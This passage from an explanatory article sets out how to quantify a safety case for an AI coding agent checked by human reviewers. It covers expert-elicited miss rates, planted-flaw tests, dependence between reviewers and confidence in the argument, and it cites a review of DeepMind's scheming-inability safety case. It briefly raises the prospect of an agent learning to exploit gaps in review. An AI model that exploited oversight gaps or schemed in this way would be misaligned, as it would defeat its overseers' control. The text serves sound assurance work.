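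The chance of a bad year depends on the panel's uncertainty about the error rate as well as on the mean. At 3.0%, the developer should expect about 3.6 harmful approvals a year, whether that is a known rate or an average over possible rates. If the rate were known to be 3.0%, the chance of ten or more harmful approvals in a year would be under 0.5%. Under the panel's distribution, it is about 9%, because a team with a higher error rate than expected would have that higher rate every month.

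The expected number of accepted harmful changes also measures harm only if those changes do roughly similar damage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) gives two examples of a single change that was accepted under ordinary oversight and did enormous damage. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024, and an erroneous code deployment in 2012 cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

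### Updating the panel's estimate with a test

An independent team now plants 100 flaws in the reviewers' ordinary work, and the reviewers miss one. The analyst updates the Beta distribution by adding the number of misses to a and the number of catches to b, so Beta(1, 32) becomes Beta(2, 131).

| | Panel alone | Panel and test |
|---|---|---|
| Median miss rate | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Mean miss rate | 3.0% | 1.5% |
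| 95th percentile | 8.9% | 3.5% |
| Expected harmful approvals a month | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Probability that the miss rate is 1% or less | 28% | 38% |

The reviewers missed one of the 100 planted flaws, which matches the developer's limit of 1%, but the expected number of harmful approvals is still 0.15 a month. That result is weak evidence that the true rate is as low as 1%, and the panel thought higher rates more likely.

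If the reviewers caught the next 67 planted flaws as well, the mean would fall to 1%, and the developer could say that expected harm met the limit. There would still be a 41% chance that the true miss rate was above 1%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the reviewers would have to catch 341 in a row. The developer should therefore state in advance whether the safety case requires an acceptable mean or a high probability that the rate is acceptable.

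The update assumes that reviewers miss planted flaws and real ones at the same rate. Suppose they miss real flaws 2.5 times as often, the ratio between the radiologists' miss rates in daily work and in their study session. The same test result then lowers the panel's mean only from 3.0% to about 2.8%, or 0.28 harmful approvals a month, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the assumption of equal rates.

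It also matters that the experts had not seen the test result when they answered. If they had, their percentiles would already reflect it, and updating would count the same 100 flaws twice. Applying the test to Beta(2, 131) a second time gives a mean of 1.3%, even though there is no new evidence.

### Adding a second reviewer

With one reviewer, the developer does not meet its limit. It could have a second engineer review every change and let a change through only if both approve. If each reviewer missed 1.5% of harmful changes and their errors were independent, about 0.02% of harmful changes would get past both.

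Real errors are seldom independent, and analysts of human reliability have long adjusted for this. THERP, the handbook method from the nuclear industry, has five levels of dependence. For moderate dependence, the probability that the second person fails, given that the first has failed, is:

(1 + 6N)/7

N is the second person's error rate when working independently. The formula amounts to assuming that the second person repeats the first one's error one time in seven and otherwise errs at rate N. The formulas for low and high dependence replace one in seven with one in 20 and one in two.

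| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer also misses | Both miss | Harmful approvals a month | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.5% | 0.02% | 0.002 | 37 years |
| Low | 6.4% | 0.10% | 0.01 | 9 years |
| Moderate | 15.6% | 0.23% | 0.02 | 3.6 years |
| High | 51% | 0.76% | 0.08 | 13 months |
| Complete | 100% | 1.5% | 0.15 | 7 months |

The joint miss rate is ten times higher under moderate dependence than under independence, which is too high to support a claim that harmful changes will get through only once in several decades. The developer only needs to claim that no more than 0.1 harmful changes a month will get through. That claim holds even at high dependence, because it requires the second reviewer to catch only about a third of the harmful changes that the first one misses.

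Even the figure for zero dependence is slightly too low, because the developer does not know the miss rate. If both reviewers have the same unknown rate, the uncertainty has an effect similar to dependence. The analyst has to average the square of the rate over its possible values, which gives 0.034% instead of 0.023%.

Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, point out that the THERP levels do not consistently cover the range of possible dependence. For a reviewer with a 0.1% miss rate, the chance of missing a flaw that the first reviewer missed jumps from 0.1% at zero dependence to about 5% at low dependence, the next level. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, try to improve the equations with measurements. The developer could collect its own measurements, but the first reviewer missed only one of the 100 planted flaws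 in the test, so a second reviewer had only one missed flaw to catch. A useful test would give second reviewers a large set of flaws that other engineers had already missed.

Systematic error could still make the conclusion wrong. Suppose that 1.1 percentage points of the 1.5% miss rate come from harmful changes with flaws that nobody on the team can recognise. The team would then let through at least 0.11 harmful changes a month, however many of its members reviewed each change. The developer could reduce this number by choosing a second reviewer with different training.

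The new arrangement may also affect how carefully people review. An engineer who knows that a colleague has already approved a change may skim it, and the colleague may have skimmed it too, expecting someone else to check. The panel estimated the error rate for people reviewing alone, so the 1.5% might no longer apply to either engineer.

### Using only the beliefs an assessor can defend

The Beta curve adds assumptions to what the experts said. For example, it assigns probabilities to miss rates of 20% and 60%, but the experts never said how likely either was. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) notes that infinitely many distributions can fit a few stated beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method for assessing safety-critical software, takes the worst result across all the distributions that fit.

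The panel's percentiles amount to four beliefs: a 5% chance that the miss rate is below 0.16%, a 45% chance that it is between 0.16% and 2.1%, a 45% chance that it is between 2.1% and 8.9%, and a 5% chance that it is higher. Before the test, the worst distribution puts each probability at the top of its interval:

0.05 × 0.16% + 0.45 × 2.1% + 0.45 × 8.9% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 10%

That is one harmful approval a month instead of 0.30. Half of that figure comes from a 5% chance that reviewers miss everything, which the experts' answers do not rule out.

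The test rules out the most extreme possibilities, because reviewers who missed everything could not have caught 99 of 100 planted flaws. The highest mean consistent with both the panel and the test is about 2.6%, or 0.26 harmful approvals a month, compared with 0.15 from the Beta curve. Adding a second reviewer reduces this to 0.04 at moderate dependence, which meets the limit, but only to 0.13 at high dependence, which does not. If the developer cannot defend the shape of the Beta curve, it needs evidence that the second reviewer catches about three in five of the flaws that the first one misses, rather than one in three.

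*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst case for software that must respond correctly each time it is needed, and shows that the worst distribution always places each interval's probability at a single point. Its comparison with a flat Beta(1, 1) distribution shows how much a full distribution can add to an assessor's confidence without anyone noticing. To be 99% sure that software will work on its next 46 uses, an assessor who starts with the flat distribution needs 4,602 tests without a failure. An assessor who can defend only three of the probabilities that the distribution implies needs about 39,000 to 47,000, depending on where the intervals lie. After one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 for the first assessor and about 52,000 to 63,000 for the second.

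The answer can also be useless. Once testing has produced a failure, an assessor with beliefs about only two intervals gets a worst-case probability of zero that the software will work in future, however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad argue that this is not too cautious, because the assessor has given no reason to exclude very unreliable software. To get a useful answer, the assessor must have evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

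Software assessors can sometimes defend a substantial probability that a simple program has no faults at all, which makes a long run without failures very persuasive. The developer can't argue this way, because nobody could defend the belief that a team of engineers never misses anything.

The method is conservative only about the assessor's initial beliefs. Salako and Muhammad assume that test results are independent, and cite earlier work in which small departures from this assumption had a significant effect. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the approach to tests that may be related. A developer whose 100 planted flaws were of only a few kinds would need such an extension. Applying the method here also requires assuming that reviewers treat planted and real flaws alike, so a developer should not present the result as the worst case.

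### Confidence in the argument around the number

All of these figures depend on an argument that could be wrong. Some changes might bypass review, or the agent might produce 50 harmful changes a month instead of ten. In their 2025 paper on confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues compare this problem to a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times in 20. That 95% describes how far to trust the forecaster. Confidence in a safety argument likewise describes how far to trust the reasoning that produced and used the miss rate, which itself describes the reviewers.

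Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that combines the two:

R = P × R(sound) + (1 − P) × R(unsound)

P is the probability that the argument is sound, R(sound) is the risk if it is, and R(unsound) is the risk if it isn't. With two reviewers and moderate dependence, R(sound) is 0.023 harmful approvals a month. Suppose the developer is 95% confident in the argument, and that if it is unsound, there are five harmful approvals a month. The total risk is 0.95 × 0.023 + 0.05 × 5, or about 0.27 a month. This is nearly three times the limit, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument is unsound.

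To meet the limit, the developer would need to be about 98.5% confident. If the reviewers' errors were fully independent, R(sound) would be ten times lower, but the developer would still need to be 98.0% confident. Further work on the miss rate would therefore achieve little. Limiting the damage from a mistaken argument would help more. If the company let the agent make 2,000 changes a month instead of 10,000, both risks would fall by a factor of five, and 90% confidence would be enough.

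The developer must also decide whether each doubt belongs in the miss rate or in P. If an expert gave a high 95th percentile because some changes might bypass review, the miss rate already includes that possibility, and including it in P would count it twice. The expert and the developer could also both leave out a doubt if each assumed the other had covered it.

A confidence of 98.5% is hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues examined one fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, which claimed that a company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The fragment's seven components were three claims supported by evidence (about detection, revision of the safety case and shutdown) and four supporting claims that justified the steps between them. Being 95% confident in the fragment would require about 99.3% confidence in every component.

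Barrett and colleagues used two methods to calculate how much confidence each of the seven components needs for overall confidence to reach 95%. The product method multiplies the seven confidences, so each must be the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27%. The sum-of-doubts method adds the doubts, so the 5% total allows 0.71% for each component, or 99.29% confidence. The product method assumes that the components are independent. Barrett and colleagues say the sum of doubts does too, but Bloomfield and Rushby correctly treat it as a lower bound on overall confidence that holds however the components are related.

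The requirement is therefore strict even without assuming that the components are independent. With 95% confidence in each of seven components, overall confidence is at least 65% by the sum of doubts, which does not assume independence, and 70% by the product, which does. It could be as high as 95% if the components all held or all failed together, but a developer would need evidence of that. Reaching 98.5% overall by the sum of doubts requires about 99.8% confidence in each component.

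Bloomfield and Rushby, whose Assurance 2.0 method supplied both calculations, no longer recommend either for general use, because both always give lower confidence as an argument grows. They now choose a formula according to how the claims support the conclusion. They take a weighted average if the claims cover separate hazards, and multiply the doubts if two claims provide independent reasons for the same conclusion, so confidence rises. Three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% can yield anything from 55% to 99.7%, depending on the formula. They consider the product exact for Barrett and colleagues' fragment, because each step matters only if the previous one has succeeded.

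Buhl and colleagues suggest that a decent safety case might combine several independent arguments, even if each one has flaws. Two independent arguments that each give 80% confidence would together give 96%. But a panel's estimate and a test with planted flaws would not be independent if the experts had relied on similar tests, because both would be too optimistic if planted flaws were easier to find than real ones.

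### Objections to putting numbers on confidence

Some safety engineers think nobody should calculate confidence in this way. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 techniques for NASA. Most proposals offered a worked example with a plausible answer, and few included any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway looked for similar examples with implausible answers and found them for most techniques. They concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether a critical system should enter service.

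In one example that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another, a technique averaged the confidence in two claims, 95% and 50%, to get 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

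Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor should check the logic first and reject any argument with such a weak premise. They also multiply by the confidence that the list is complete, which reduces 86.4% to 0.009%. They say splitting should not raise the average much, because a tenth of the evidence should earn less confidence than the whole.

Bloomfield and Rushby's replies deal well with the extreme cases, but their method can also give strange results. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an independent analysis gives 90%. The method combines these into 99.5%, then multiplies by 90% confidence that the two are adequate and independent, which leaves about 90%. Adding the second source of evidence has therefore lowered confidence below the 95% from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby also don't offer the kind of validation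 that Graydon and Holloway asked for, such as evidence that arguments with a calculated confidence of 95% turn out to be sound about 95% of the time.

Numbers can also make a judgment look more exact than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Describing risk in words is no safer. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure.

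The objections are weaker against the miss rate than against confidence in the argument, because trials can test a panel's estimates of how often reviewers miss flaws, but nobody has a long record of AI safety cases that proved right or wrong. A developer can still use the formula for R without claiming to know P, by working out that its decision requires 98.5% confidence and asking whether anyone would defend that figure. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case in 2026, two members of the team assigned probabilities to weigh some of the evidence. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they had no direct use for the numbers.

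### What a reviewer should see, and when the estimate expires

Barrett and colleagues reviewed a safety case for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. The published case did not define severe harm, and the reviewers could not tell whether it covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. They were also unsure whether the company had used the case when deciding to deploy the model. An elicited miss rate would be just as hard to review without this kind of context.

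An outside reviewer should ask the developer for these records:

- The exact wording of every question, including the definition of a harmful flaw and the reviewers' workload, and a statement of which decision the estimate supports.
- Every seed question with its true answer and each expert's score, including any seeds that the analyst dropped and the reasons.
- Each expert's percentiles for the target question. If seven of eight experts have a mean of 1% and the eighth has a mean of 20%, the equal-weighted mean is 3.4%, which hides the disagreement.
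- The combined distribution under performance weights and equal weights, and with each expert and each seed removed in turn.
- Written dissent, especially about possibilities that the question left out. An expert who thinks the agent will learn to exploit a gap in review may be unable to express this in three percentiles.
- The calculation from the panel's distribution to the decision, with the test results, the assumed dependence between reviewers and the assumptions that would reverse the conclusion.
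- The date on which the estimate expires, and the events that would end it sooner.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. They point out that the DeepMind case relied on the AI lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are actively trying to improve. A code review case has the same problem, since the developer is trying to build an agent with fewer obvious flaws.

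Ordinary test results do not require a new panel. The analyst can use them to update the Beta distribution each month, and the estimate will gradually depend less on the experts. A new elicitation is necessary when the old question no longer describes the work. That would happen if the developer retrained the agent or gave it access to different software, if reviewers had to read many more than 50 changes a day, or if they began to use an AI assistant. Discovering a harmful flaw of a kind that no expert had considered should also prompt a new elicitation, even if the total number of misses was still low.

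The developer should also set a numerical trigger for convening a new panel. If Beta(2, 131) correctly describes the reviewers' miss rate, the chance that they will miss four or more of the next 50 planted flaws is about 2%. A result that bad would suggest that something had changed or the original estimate was wrong, and averaging it into the old distribution would understate the problem. Until a new panel met, the developer could no longer use the old miss rate to justify the agent's access and would have to restrict what the agent could change.
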